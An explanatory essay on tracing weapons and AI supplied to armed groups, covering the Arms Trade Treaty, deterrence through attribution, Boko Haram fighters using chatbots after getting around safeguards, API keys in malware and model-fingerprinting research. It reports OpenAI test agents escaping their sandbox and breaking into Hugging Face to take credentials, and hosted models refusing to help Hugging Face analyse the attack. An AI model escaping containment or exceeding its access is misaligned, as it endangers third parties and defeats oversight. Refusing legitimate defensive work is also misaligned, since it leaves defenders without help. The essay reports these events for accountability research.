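The Arms Trade Treaty bars its parties from authorising arms transfers that would breach a UN embargo, or that they know would be used to commit genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. An exporting state must also assess the risk of diversion, and it must refuse an export if there is an overriding risk of serious violations. If it discovers that weapons have been diverted, it must take appropriate measures. Bulgaria and Britain are parties, but the UAE had signed but not ratified the treaty when the war began.

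Published traces are important because of the word "knows". Before anyone documented Bulgarian mortar rounds in Darfur, Bulgaria could reasonably have trusted an Emirati promise not to re-export them, but afterwards its officials had to weigh that promise against the evidence. The same applies to the European governments whose rockets the United States had passed on to Syrian fighters. The treaty covers engines less clearly, because a manufacturer may sell the same model for ordinary trucks.

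### Does being named deter suppliers?

The most optimistic claim about attribution concerns nuclear weapons. Lieber and Press (2013) argued in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* that no government would give terrorists a bomb, because the victim would soon trace it to that government and retaliate devastatingly.

The argument has two stages. The first uses records of past attacks to measure how often investigators identify the terrorist group responsible. They did so in 97 per cent of attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally. The related policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, gives 73 per cent for high-casualty attacks in general. It also says that investigators "almost always" identify the guilty group, which overstates the 73 per cent figure. The gap between the two figures suggests that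 identification depends heavily on who the victim is, since rich countries can devote more people and money to an investigation.

The second stage is to trace the group to its sponsor, which Lieber and Press do by elimination. Few countries sponsor terrorism, few groups have more than one sponsor, and of the sponsors only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. The 97 per cent figure therefore measures how often investigators identify the group, not the state behind it. Although groups often claim their attacks, sponsors deny involvement.

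One reply is that deliberate transfer is only part of the danger, a point made in the title of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013). The Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* says terrorists could also get a weapon through a state's negligence. It counts nine nuclear-armed states and 26 with weapons-grade material in civilian stocks, so there are many more possible sources than sponsors. Pakistan, the only country Lieber and Press did not eliminate, also faced attempts by radical Islamists to infiltrate its nuclear programme. Material traced to Pakistan might therefore have been stolen from the government, just as a rifle traced to a state might have been captured.

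Lieber and Press could answer that a victim would not wait for certainty. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism* retells their example of an attack on Israel by Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that Iran supports. They doubt that uncertainty about Iran's role would stop Israel from retaliating. If they are right, deterrence depends less on good evidence than on the victim's willingness to act without it. That willingness also endangers states that had nothing to do with the attack.

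The role of the punishment becomes clear if we suppose that a government simply weighs costs against benefits. Supplying a group then pays when:

benefit > chance of being named × cost of being named

In an example with invented values, a supplier gains 1 from supplying an armed group. If being named would bring nuclear retaliation, a loss of 1,000, then a chance of just over 1 in 1,000 of being named is enough to deter the supplier. If the only consequence is critical reports, a loss of 0.5, the supplier gains more than it loses even when it is certain to be named. Better tracing raises the chance of being named, but it can't deter a supplier that would lose less from being named than it gains from supplying the group.

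Suppliers of conventional weapons have mostly continued after being named. The UN panel called the allegations against the UAE credible in January 2024, and the Colombians set up their base in Nyala, South Darfur, more than a year later, in March 2025. If the later findings are right, being named did not stop the supply. Siemon Wezeman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told Business Standard that the UAE has also sent weapons to the Libyan National Army despite a UN embargo. Iran, which denies arming the Houthis, has faced similar findings for years while cargoes have kept arriving. The United States rejected the 1986 judgment against it, vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance, and went on funding the contras.

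These cases cannot show that attribution never deters states, because a government that decided against supplying a group leaves nothing for investigators to find. Fear of being named may also change how states supply weapons. A sponsor that hires a private company, ships through a neighbouring country and mixes old rifles with new ones evidently expects exposure to do it some harm. But it can often limit that harm by hiding its role while continuing the supply.

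The consequences have so far fallen mainly on parties other than the UAE. In February 2026 the Security Council's committee added four RSF commanders to its Sudan sanctions list but no foreign suppliers, according to the UN (2026). The most visible consequence for the UAE is diplomatic. In October it nominated Lana Nusseibeh, its former ambassador to the UN, for Secretary-General, and Sudan and human rights groups have criticized her past denials of Emirati support for the RSF.

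Exporters may be easier to influence than sponsors, because they have export laws to apply and often have less at stake in the war. Several EU states suspended licences to Uganda after CAR showed them where their weapons were going. Britain, by contrast, appears to have increased its licensing to the UAE. In allAfrica's *UK Call to Publish Darfur Experts' Report Raises Questions Over Military Exports* (2026), Amjad Farid, an adviser to Sudan's ruling council, says that British licences for military aircraft, drones and related equipment were worth £4 million in 2023, £87 million in 2024 and £77 million in 2025. Farid speaks for one side in the war, and licensed equipment is not always delivered, so the figures don't show that British equipment went to Sudan. If the figures are correct, Britain licensed far more of this equipment for the UAE after the UN panel's 2024 report than in the year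 before it.

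## What AI do armed groups use, and what evidence does each route of supply leave?

Armed groups use AI mainly to make propaganda, but former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, say they also asked commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT for help with attacks and weapons. Almost anyone can sign up for these services. Investigators can identify a chatbot's developer from its name, but to find out who gave the group access, they need records that companies and governments mostly keep private.

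### What armed groups have done with AI

The UN team that monitors Islamic State and al-Qaeda for the Security Council wrote that terrorist groups had become more proficient with AI, "primarily in propaganda", and were good at combining it with visual effects to recruit people. The team did not consider this "a step change in capability". Its report, published with the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026), uses information received up to 15 December 2025.

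Other accounts from 2025 are similar. GNET (2025), the website of a research network on extremism and technology, reported that Islamic State's West African branch, ISWAP, used AI to edit videos and written messages. In December, Fortune (2025) reported that militant groups were experimenting with AI but were unsure how to use it. MEMRI (2025), an American institute that monitors jihadist media, studied how such groups had used AI since 2022, covering propaganda, recruitment and operations.

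In July 2026, Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge published a much more detailed account, based on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two factions, one of which is ISWAP. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, according to ADF Magazine. They described AI as a "go-to problem-solver" that had helped them plan attacks, troubleshoot weapons and design explosive devices, after users got around some of the safeguards. MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) names the chatbots as ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Both factions set up AI units, and organisers gathered senior people to watch a demonstration on a projector, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

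AI did not always help the fighters. When trenches around military bases stopped ISWAP's attacks, its commanders asked AI how to jump over the trenches on motorcycles, as in a film. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

The interviews are good evidence that members used chatbots, since the interviewees had been there and Juelich had worked on the subject for almost a decade. They are weaker evidence of how much the chatbots' answers helped, because a former fighter may exaggerate what his group could do, and only the chatbot companies could check his story against records of the conversations. The interview dates are also uncertain. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) gives 2023 and 2024, with some interviews in 2025, but the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026)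 gives 2025 and 2026. The later dates fit better with ADF Magazine's statement that the interviewees had last been involved with the groups in 2024. Either way, most of the interviewees' first-hand knowledge concerns models that are now about two years old.

Juelich thinks earlier assessments underestimated how much terrorist groups use AI. One likely reason is that anyone can study the propaganda these groups publish, while their questions to chatbots are private. By August 2026, UN officials were describing a wider range of uses. Carmen Cantor, of the UN's counter-terrorism directorate, told the Security Council that terrorist groups used AI tools for propaganda, recruitment, fundraising and "operational purposes", according to Anadolu Agency's *UN warns ISIS remains 'resilient,' adapting to new technologies*. These uses may not give the groups new abilities. Asia Times summarises a July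 2026 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, arguing that AI makes existing terrorist tactics cheaper, faster and easier. Juelich likewise calls Boko Haram's use of AI "conventional".

These accounts describe what groups have done, whereas much writing about terrorists and AI concerns what they might do. In 2024, for example, Brookings' *The implications of the AI boom for nonstate armed actors* suggested that armed groups could use AI to predict the movements of soldiers and police. Tests of chatbots are not evidence of use either, because they measure what information a terrorist could get from the models. DW reports that researchers sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases and got usable information from 32 per cent of the requests.

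A drone attack by an armed group does not prove that the group used AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a report that Ukrainian forces have spent much of the past year attacking with drones that use AI software to coordinate their strikes, with limited human oversight. That report calls this the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat, but the user is a state. UN monitors counted seven drone attacks by ISWAP between January and October 2025, compared with one in all of 2024, but people could have flown all of those drones by remote control. Likewise, 25 pilots could have flown the swarm of 25 drones in the Sahel. To tell whether AI was involved, investigators would need the drones' software or a recording of their radio links.

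### Four routes of supply

An armed group can get AI in at least four ways, and the supplier is a different party in each.

| Route | Possible supplier | Evidence the group may leave | Evidence others may hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The company that runs it, or whoever shared or sold an account | Saved conversations, access keys | Account, payment and usage records |
| Open-weight model | Whoever gave the group a copy, if anyone did | Model files, settings, saved conversations | Download records |
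| Product with AI inside | Whoever sold or gave the product to the group | Computer board, chip numbers, stored files | Sales and activation records |
| System or training from a state | The state | Unreleased software, official equipment, trained members | Orders, contracts, travel and payment records |

The routes can overlap. A state might pay for a group's chatbot accounts, for instance, or give it drones with an open-weight model installed.

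### Accounts and payments

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and people use it over the internet. The provider is often the developer, though other companies also run models for customers. Every question to the model passes through the provider's computers, whereas a rifle factory usually has no contact with the rebel who ends up with its rifle. If a fighter opens an account himself, the provider is supplying him directly, probably without knowing who he is.

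If a sympathiser abroad opens an AI account and shares the password with an armed group, he is the supplier. The provider's records would contain his name, much as an arsenal's register contains the name of the army that lost a rifle.

An account record may include an email address or phone number, the date the account was opened, the network addresses it was used from, and the conversations. Each of these can be innocent or misleading. A network address in north-eastern Nigeria shows roughly where someone connected, but that person could be a student, and a fighter can route his connection through another country. The conversations are usually more informative, because they may mention a place, a commander or a planned attack that investigators can check.

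Payment data can identify a person through a bank. According to the security company Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, attackers look for access they can steal or get free because a payment method leaves a trail for investigators. Many chatbots also have free versions, which leave no payment record.

A group can have many accounts. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich wants companies to test their systems against trained groups that "share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back". Switching accounts makes a group harder for a provider to keep out, but it also creates more records. If the provider finds that ten accounts share a phone or a bank card, one person or a small circle probably opened them all.

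Investigators would usually start from a captured phone. It may contain a chatbot app that is still logged in, which identifies the provider and the account. They then have to ask the provider for any other records, and police with a court order are more likely to get them than a research organisation that can only ask. They also need to ask quickly, because companies do not keep every conversation indefinitely.

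### Access keys inside malicious programs

Some programs contact a hosted model by themselves. They send an access key, a long password that the provider uses to identify which account to charge. Anyone who recovers the program may be able to read the key.

A malicious program that relies on AI asks a model to write harmful code while the program is running, so ordinary scanners may not find that code in the file. But the program still has to contain its access key and its written instructions for the model, as Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro explain in *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, used this in 2025 to look for such programs.

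The format of a key can identify the provider. OpenAI's keys contain a recognisable encoded identifier. Red Hot Cyber's *First malware with integrated GPT-4 discovered* gives the example of "sk-ant-api03", which appears at the start of keys from Anthropic. The researchers searched a year's worth of files on VirusTotal, a service to which people upload suspicious files, and found more than 7,000 that contained over 6,000 different keys.

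Most of those files were harmless, and their programmers had left a key in by mistake, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. Such leaks make keys weaker evidence of who used them. The provider that issued a key can trace it to an account, but the account holder may be a programmer whose key somebody copied. That programmer would be the last lawful holder of the access and not the supplier, like the owner of a rifle that a thief stole and sold.

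A key shared by two programs is more useful, because there were nearly as many different keys as files. If investigators found the same key in malicious programs recovered from two groups, the programs would probably have a common source. The main alternative explanation is that the key leaked publicly and two people copied it separately.

An API key identifies the company that issued it, which may not be the model's developer. For example, an American company can host a Chinese open-weight model, and an investigator who saw only the model's name might send a request for information to the wrong country.

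Armed groups are not known to have made the programs that SentinelLABS highlighted. One set belongs to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. TechRadar's *Hackers are using GPT-4 to build a virtual assistant* reports that another program, MalTerminal, used GPT-4 and may be the earliest of its kind, but that the researchers found no sign anyone had deployed it and it was probably a prototype or testing tool. The method would also work on any programs an armed group wrote, but a fighter who types questions into a phone app leaves no such key.

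### What providers publish

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish threat reports about people who have misused their models. In a typical report, the company describes what a set of accounts did, says who it thinks was behind them and announces that it has closed them. These reports can contain evidence that only the company could collect, such as the order in which a user asked questions.

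Outsiders can rarely check AI companies' reports of misuse by armed groups. The company chooses the cases, decides which details to leave out and usually keeps the conversations private. It has a commercial reason to show that its safeguards work, and a reason to say little about users it noticed late. The number of reported cases is also a poor guide to which model armed groups prefer, because a provider that looks harder will find more cases. Counts of weapons by country have the same problem.

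Even an honest and careful AI provider will miss some use by armed groups. For example, a question about jumping a trench on a motorcycle could come from a stunt rider. The provider has little reason to look at the account unless the user also mentions a military base.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A case from outside armed conflict shows how much can depend on a provider's records. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download, announced that an intruder had broken into some of its systems. The intruder was a collection of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves.

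Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 of the agents' actions and could reconstruct what they had done and which credentials (passwords and access keys) they had touched. But its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company did not know which model powered the agents. The model could have been a hosted one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or an open-weight one without restrictions.

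The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could hack. They had escaped from the closed test environment and gone looking for material that would help them with their tasks. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later an alert pointed OpenAI to strange activity on its internal systems, which at first seemed unrelated.

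The technical report that OpenAI published in August describes how the two companies made the connection on 20 July. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that this was how OpenAI discovered its own responsibility. The companies then compared other records:

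| Evidence | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Two that it had already replaced | The same two, among files its agents had stored |
| Account on an outside service | Appeared in its investigation | Known to be where the agents stored files |
| Name of an OpenAI server | Appeared in its investigation | Its own server |
| Model and purpose | Unknown on 16 July | Records of its own tests |

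The server's name could eventually have led Hugging Face to OpenAI, but a criminal who had taken over the server would have left the same name behind. OpenAI could rule out a takeover because it had records of its own agents at work.

OpenAI developed the models and operated the agents, so it had its own reasons to investigate. If an armed group had run the agents on a hosted model, the provider would have had records of the agents' requests, but might not have looked at them until somebody asked. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no AI company would have had any records.

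This case is better supported than most provider reports because two companies with separate records found the same credentials and the same account. Outside checking of the rest was limited. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the break-in but not earlier warnings, such as the one on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected unusual activity from the same kind of test and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI's own account is the main source for that decision.

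### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it. When Hugging Face investigated an attack, the hosted models it tried first refused to analyse it because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, and none of the attack data left the company. The model's developer would have received no record of this work, and would receive none if an armed group ran the same model on a laptop.

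PromptLock, a prototype of ransomware (a program that locks a victim's files for money), runs OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss:20b locally. An investigator can therefore name OpenAI as the model's developer, but OpenAI doesn't have the account or payment records that could identify the user of a hosted model.

A developer that publishes a model makes it available to everyone, so calling the developer a particular group's supplier explains very little. The term is more useful for someone who did something for that group, such as delivering a computer with the model installed. Someone who sells the group an altered model is also a supplier. Brookings describes two tools sold on hidden parts of the internet, WormGPT and FraudGPT, which may derive from an open-weight model called GPT-J. The supplier of such a tool is its seller, not the developer of the original model. Altered open-weight models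 often have weak safeguards or none.

A captured computer may contain the model's files, the date they were copied and the settings of the program that runs them. If a file is identical to one that a developer has published, the investigator knows which version the group had. Matching an altered model to its developer is harder. Because every download of a version is identical, the file cannot show which copy it came from. Like a lot number, it identifies only the batch, which in this case can include any number of copies.

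The website that hosted the model file may have a record of each download, including the time and network address. A popular model could have millions of these records, and the group may have got its copy from another website or on a memory stick. Conversations saved on the group's computer are likely to be more useful, because they can show what the group asked and sometimes who taught it to use the model. If the computer is destroyed, no provider has another copy of them.

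Finding that an armed group uses a popular open-weight model provides almost no evidence about whether a state supplied it, because the group could have downloaded it with or without a sponsor.

### Drones and other products with AI inside

A drone that recognises targets needs a computer on board, or a radio link to one on the ground. Three different companies may have made the drone, the chip and the software, and the armed group may not have dealt with any of them, since it may have got the drone from a shop or a smuggler.

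Investigators who recover such a drone should copy its memory before they switch it on, because starting it may overwrite files. They can then examine several kinds of evidence:

- The computer board usually carries a manufacturer's name, a model number and often a serial number. These show what the board could do, but not what it did. A board powerful enough to recognise vehicles may only have been processing video.
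- The chips have date codes, and some also contain a unique number that software can read. Grinding the marks off the chip's surface does not remove that number.
- Stored model files can show whether the drone had any AI for guidance. A list of the objects it was trained to recognise may come with them. If the list names a particular army's vehicles, somebody probably adapted the model for that war.
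- Flight records may include places where the drone flew before the group had it. A test flight over a foreign air base would be much better evidence of supply than any chip.

A chip's number is useful only if companies have kept records linking it to a buyer. The chip maker may have sold it to a distributor, which sold it to the maker of the board, which sold the board to a drone company. An investigator needs an answer from each of them to reach a shop. The trace of the Houthi drone's voltage regulator stopped at the first company. A product that the buyer has to activate online can be quicker to trace, because its manufacturer may know which account first used it and where.

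A crash or fire can destroy the memory, and encryption can make it unreadable. Software is also easier to replace than a chip. The group may have bought an ordinary drone and installed a downloaded model, in which case the hardware and the AI had different suppliers. An investigator who traced only the board would find the shop that sold the hardware but not the person who provided the software.

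### Systems and training from a state

A state could give an armed group a finished system, run a model for the group on government computers, or send instructors. The state would then be the supplier even if a private company in another country had developed the model.

An unreleased model, such as one a government developed for its own army, would be the clearest physical evidence. In an invented example, investigators would find such a model on 20 in 100 computers captured from groups the government supports, and on 1 in 1,000 computers captured from other groups, which might have stolen it. Finding the model would then give a likelihood ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.001 = 200 in favour of the government supporting the group. Investigators could not tell from the files whether the government decided to supply the model or a corrupt officer sold it, because the files would be the same in both cases.

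If the state runs the model itself, the group's phones may contain little more than a web address and a password. The state would then hold all the usage records and have no reason to share them. Investigators may be able to trace the address to a company that rents out computers, and that company's payment records may identify a ministry or a front company.

Training is harder to trace because it may leave no files. Boko Haram's factions taught their own members with a projector, and fighters taught by a foreign officer might use the same chatbots in the same way. Skill is therefore poor evidence of a sponsor, especially when lessons are free online. Investigators have to ask people, as Juelich did when she asked who had introduced the militants to AI. If a witness can name an instructor and a place, investigators can check the account against travel records, as with the Colombian who described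 his training at an Emirati base.

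## Can a model be matched to its developer?

Investigators can often trace a model to the published model it came from, even if they can only question it and don't have its files. The evidence is strongest when they have the files and weakest when they have only text the model wrote. Like a factory mark, a match identifies the developer of the original model but not the supplier.

The tests assess whether the recovered model derives from model A, through further training, merging or compression, or was trained independently. Most tests will also find two models related if both derive from a third, even though neither derives from the other. An investigator can therefore often identify a model's family, and with it the original developer, without knowing who made the latest changes.

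### Matching the file

The simplest method is to check whether the recovered file is identical to a published one. Investigators can do this with a hash function, a standard program that turns a file of any size into a short code. Identical files always have the same code, and nobody has yet found two different files that share a code under a modern hash function. An investigator with a list of the codes of published models can compare the recovered file's code with thousands of them in seconds.

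However, changing even one number in the file changes the code completely, so comparing codes can't show that two files are nearly identical. Training the model on a few more documents, compressing it to fit on a laptop or just saving it in another format produces a new code. A matching code is therefore almost conclusive evidence of which model the group has, but the lack of a match is no evidence that the model is original.

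### Comparing the weights

To recognise an altered model, investigators can compare its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with those of known models. A large model has billions of weights, which its developer sets at random before training. Two developers who work separately therefore end with different weights, even if they use the same design and data. Someone who trains a finished model further starts from its existing weights and usually changes them only slightly.

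*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether one model derives from another, based on the order of the small computing units in each layer. This order is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their connections does not change the model's answers. For each unit in model A, the test looks for the most similar unit in model B. If B derives from A, the first unit should match the first, the second should match the second, and so on. If the models are independent, every order of matches is equally likely.

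A layer with ten units has 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so an independent model would match all ten in the right order about once in 3.6 million tries. Real layers have thousands of units, so the test can detect a relationship even when many of the matches are wrong. Its result is a p-value, the probability that an independent model would match at least this well by chance.

The researchers compared 21 models of the same design, and the test found all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. One of the models, Llemma, was built from Llama 2 and then trained on another 750 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself.

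The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a model that leaked from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2-70B. An investigator who found Miqu on a captured computer could therefore name Meta as the developer of the original model, but could not tell from the weights that Mistral had altered that model or who had leaked the result.

This version of the test fails if someone shuffles the units after training, so Zhu and colleagues built another that first pairs units by their activations, the numbers they produce in response to an input. The new test works on models of different designs and can show which parts of one model came from another. For example, it identified the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. It still detected the relationship between models after the researchers retrained entire layers from scratch, as a holder trying to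 hide a model's origin might do.

The more robust test has no mathematical guarantee. On the 141 unrelated pairs, its results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be. This suggests that its ordinary error rates are right, but 141 pairs are too few to show whether a very low result occurs by chance once in a thousand cases or once in a million.

If investigators find an armed group's open-weight model on a captured laptop, they have the weights and should compare them with those of known models. If somebody else runs the model for the group, investigators may only be able to ask it questions.

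### Using the order of the training data

A developer can recognise its own model from the model's answers if the developer kept a record of the order in which the model saw its training data. Language models remember recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones, and traces of this order survive further training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on this effect.

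The developer takes a sample of its training examples and measures how probable the suspect model considers each one. It then calculates:

ρ = rank correlation between log P(example) and the example's position in training

P(example) is the probability that the suspect model assigns to the text. The correlation, ρ, runs from −1 to 1. It should be slightly positive if the suspect derives from the developer's model and close to zero if it doesn't.

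The p-value depends on the developer having shuffled its data at random before training, which is common practice. If the suspect model is unconnected to that training run, the real order should correlate no more strongly than any other random order. The developer could shuffle the positions 999 times and calculate the correlation each time. If the real order gave the highest of the 1,000 correlations, the p-value would be 1 in 1,000. The researchers instead used the known distribution of the correlation, which gives much smaller p-values without any shuffling.

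The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. Chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.01 or higher about one time in six with 10,000 examples, but only about once in 10²³ with a million. (These probabilities come from the standard formula, not the study.) The researchers also compared the suspect model with an unrelated one, to correct for some texts being easier to predict than others. This reduced the number of questions they needed about tenfold.

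Researchers tested more than 40 models that others had made from Pythia and OLMo, two families whose training data is public. The original models had between 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the p-value was about 1 in 100 million or lower. The alterations to the three Pythia versions with the weakest results had also made them much worse than the original at predicting ordinary text.

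The test also exposed a mistake in a model's documentation. Pythia-2.8b-deduped was named and described as a model trained on a version of the data without duplicates, but the test strongly indicated, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, that its developers had used the version with duplicates.

Whoever holds the suspect model does not have to reveal its probabilities, because the developer can estimate them from the model's ordinary answers. The main obstacle is that the test requires knowing the order of the training data, and most developers keep their data secret. An investigator would therefore have to ask the developer to run the test and could not check the result independently. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders could repeat the test on that part.

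### When only text survives

Sometimes investigators have only a collection of propaganda that the model may have written, without the model itself or access to it. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two ways of testing text alone.

One method looks for short sequences in a model's output that also appear in the training data, and checks whether more of them come from late in training. The researchers write that this takes several hundred thousand tokens, but their results suggest that it takes more. With 640,000 tokens from an unaltered Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.3, too high to count as evidence. With 1.28 million tokens, roughly a million words, it was 0.025. Further training made detection harder, and after another 43,000 steps on top of the first 100,000, even 19.2 million tokens were not enough.

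The other method needs only a few hundred tokens of text but far more computing. The developer repeats the last part of training several times, with the same data in a different order each time. It then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained ones. On toy models with 3 million parameters, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001.

The researchers also used three existing versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model whose last phase of training differed only in the order of the data. With 640 tokens, the median p-value was 0.0014, but in a quarter of the trials it was above 0.06. On the toy models, the method stopped working after further training on as little as 1 per cent of the original amount of data.

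Neither method is practical yet for a single propaganda message. The first needs a very large amount of text from the same model, and the second needs a developer willing to repeat part of an expensive training run. A person may also have edited or translated the message, and neither experiment tested this.

### Questions that identify a model

Other tests need no training data. The investigator asks the original model and the suspect model the same carefully chosen questions and compares the answers.

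Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, tested whether one model was derived from another using a method they call LLMPrint. Each question asks the model for a random word and ends with a string of text chosen by a computer to make the original model slightly more likely to answer with one particular word than another. A derived model should show the same preference on most of about 300 such questions. The researchers measured how often unrelated models agreed with the original and set the threshold for a match above that level.

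LLMPrint was tested on five original models and about 700 altered versions. Using only the models' answers, it recognised between 81 and 98 per cent of the altered versions, depending on the original and the kind of alteration, and wrongly matched at most 1.5 per cent of the unrelated models. Most of the versions it missed had lost much of their general ability.

Hu and colleagues also tested holders who tried to avoid detection. A holder who knew the exact questions and word pairs could escape detection completely, but when the holder knew only the general method, LLMPrint still recognised nearly all the models. The questions therefore have to stay secret, because publishing them to prove one case would weaken the method in later cases. This secrecy makes a result hard for outsiders to check.

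*Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ZeroPrint, a method that measures how a model's answers change when the question changes slightly. It prompts the model to complete a piece of code, then replaces a few words with similar ones and prompts it again. The changes in the answers give a rough estimate of the model's gradient, meaning how sensitive its output is to each part of the input. The researchers show mathematically, for a simplified model, that this sensitivity carries more information about the model's weights than the answers do.

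With 200 questions, ZeroPrint recognised 36.6 per cent of derived models at a threshold that wrongly matched 1 per cent of unrelated ones. An older method with access to the models' internals recognised 63.4 per cent on the same collection. To test whether ZeroPrint could be evaded, the researchers rephrased the questions and added noise to the output, and the fingerprints remained similar. But they reported this for only two models and gave similarity scores instead of detection rates, so it is unclear how many models a holder could hide this way.

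Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) introduced Stemma, which tests whether one model was derived from another by looking for shared mistakes, as a teacher who suspects copying would. It selects 40 multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model seldom does. In one example, a derived model gave the same answer as the original on 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model did so on 10. With 40 questions chosen at random, the figures were much closer, at 32 and 21.

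The researchers tested Stemma on 770 pairs of models, of which 98 were related. It recognised 87.8 per cent of the related pairs when they allowed 1 per cent of the unrelated ones to match. On another 1,260 pairs, which included models with different instructions and settings, it recognised 93.5 per cent. They assumed that the holder did not try to evade the test. They also ran the earlier methods on the 770 pairs, with much worse results than the original studies had reported:

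| Method | Derived models recognised, own study | Unrelated models wrongly matched, own study | Derived models recognised in Stemma's comparison, with 1% wrongly matched | Resisting holder tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMPrint | 81–98% | 0–1.5% | 7% | Yes |
| ZeroPrint | 37% | 1% | 19% | Yes |
| Stemma | 88% | 1% | 88% | No |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, because Stemma's developers chose the conditions. In half the tests, they questioned the original model in a plain format and many of the suspects in a chat format, which changes the wording of the answers. When all the models used the plain format, the best older method recognised 82 per cent and Stemma recognised 90 per cent. But a real investigator often can't choose the format, so LLMPrint's fall from over 80 per cent to 7 is still a serious concern. None of these rates measures how accurate a test would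 be on a model from a battlefield.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, compare the suspect model with many candidates at once. Their method finds the candidate whose answers are closest to the suspect's and tests whether the match is closer than chance would explain. If it is, the method adds that candidate to a list of likely ancestors and repeats the test on the rest until no candidate passes. In trials with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list contained both 96 per cent of the time and averaged 2.1 models.

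Given enough questions, the method is mathematically guaranteed to miss a true ancestor in no more than a chosen share of cases, such as 5 per cent. But the guarantee doesn't limit how often an innocent developer's model is listed, which is the more serious mistake for someone about to make an accusation. The main experiments also used models with no more than 3 billion parameters, and didn't test cases where the holder tried to hide a model's origin.

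### Five false matches among 500 models

Even a 1 per cent error rate causes trouble when an investigator has no suspect and compares the recovered model with everything available. Suppose there are 500 candidates, exactly one of which is the true ancestor, and the test has Stemma's rates:

expected false matches = 499 × 0.01 ≈ 5

expected true matches = 1 × 0.878 ≈ 0.9

chance that a given match is right = 0.878 ÷ (0.878 + 4.99) ≈ 15%

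A match from this test has a likelihood ratio of 0.878 ÷ 0.01, or about 88. But each of the 500 candidates started with odds of only 1 to 499, so a candidate that matches is still probably not the true ancestor. If the true ancestor were not among the 500, the investigator would still expect about five false matches.

The same test is much more useful if other evidence has already shortened the list. If the settings on the captured computer narrow the candidates to five, the expected number of false matches is 0.04, and the chance that a match is right rises to 96 per cent.

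The 1 per cent rate is uncertain. Stemma's developers set the threshold using 672 unrelated pairs, so the rate is based on about seven false matches, and the same 56 models appear repeatedly in those pairs. If the real rate were 2 per cent, the investigator would get about ten false matches among the 500.

A second test on the matches helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative, so two tests that compare answers could both produce the same false match. Comparing the weights, or using the developer's training order, is a better second test. With a false-match threshold of 1 in 100 million per candidate, the expected number of false matches among 500 candidates is about 0.000005.

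Zhang and colleagues themselves warn against basing an attribution on Stemma alone, and recommend considering it alongside documents, licences and other technical evidence.

### Watermarks

All these tests use fingerprints, which are properties that a model acquires during training without anyone planning them. A watermark is a signal that the developer plants on purpose. It is closer to a serial number, because it works only if the developer applied it before the model left its hands. A fingerprint test can still be used years after release, on a model whose developer never expected to need one. (Some researchers also call planted signals fingerprints, so a reader needs to check which kind a study means.)

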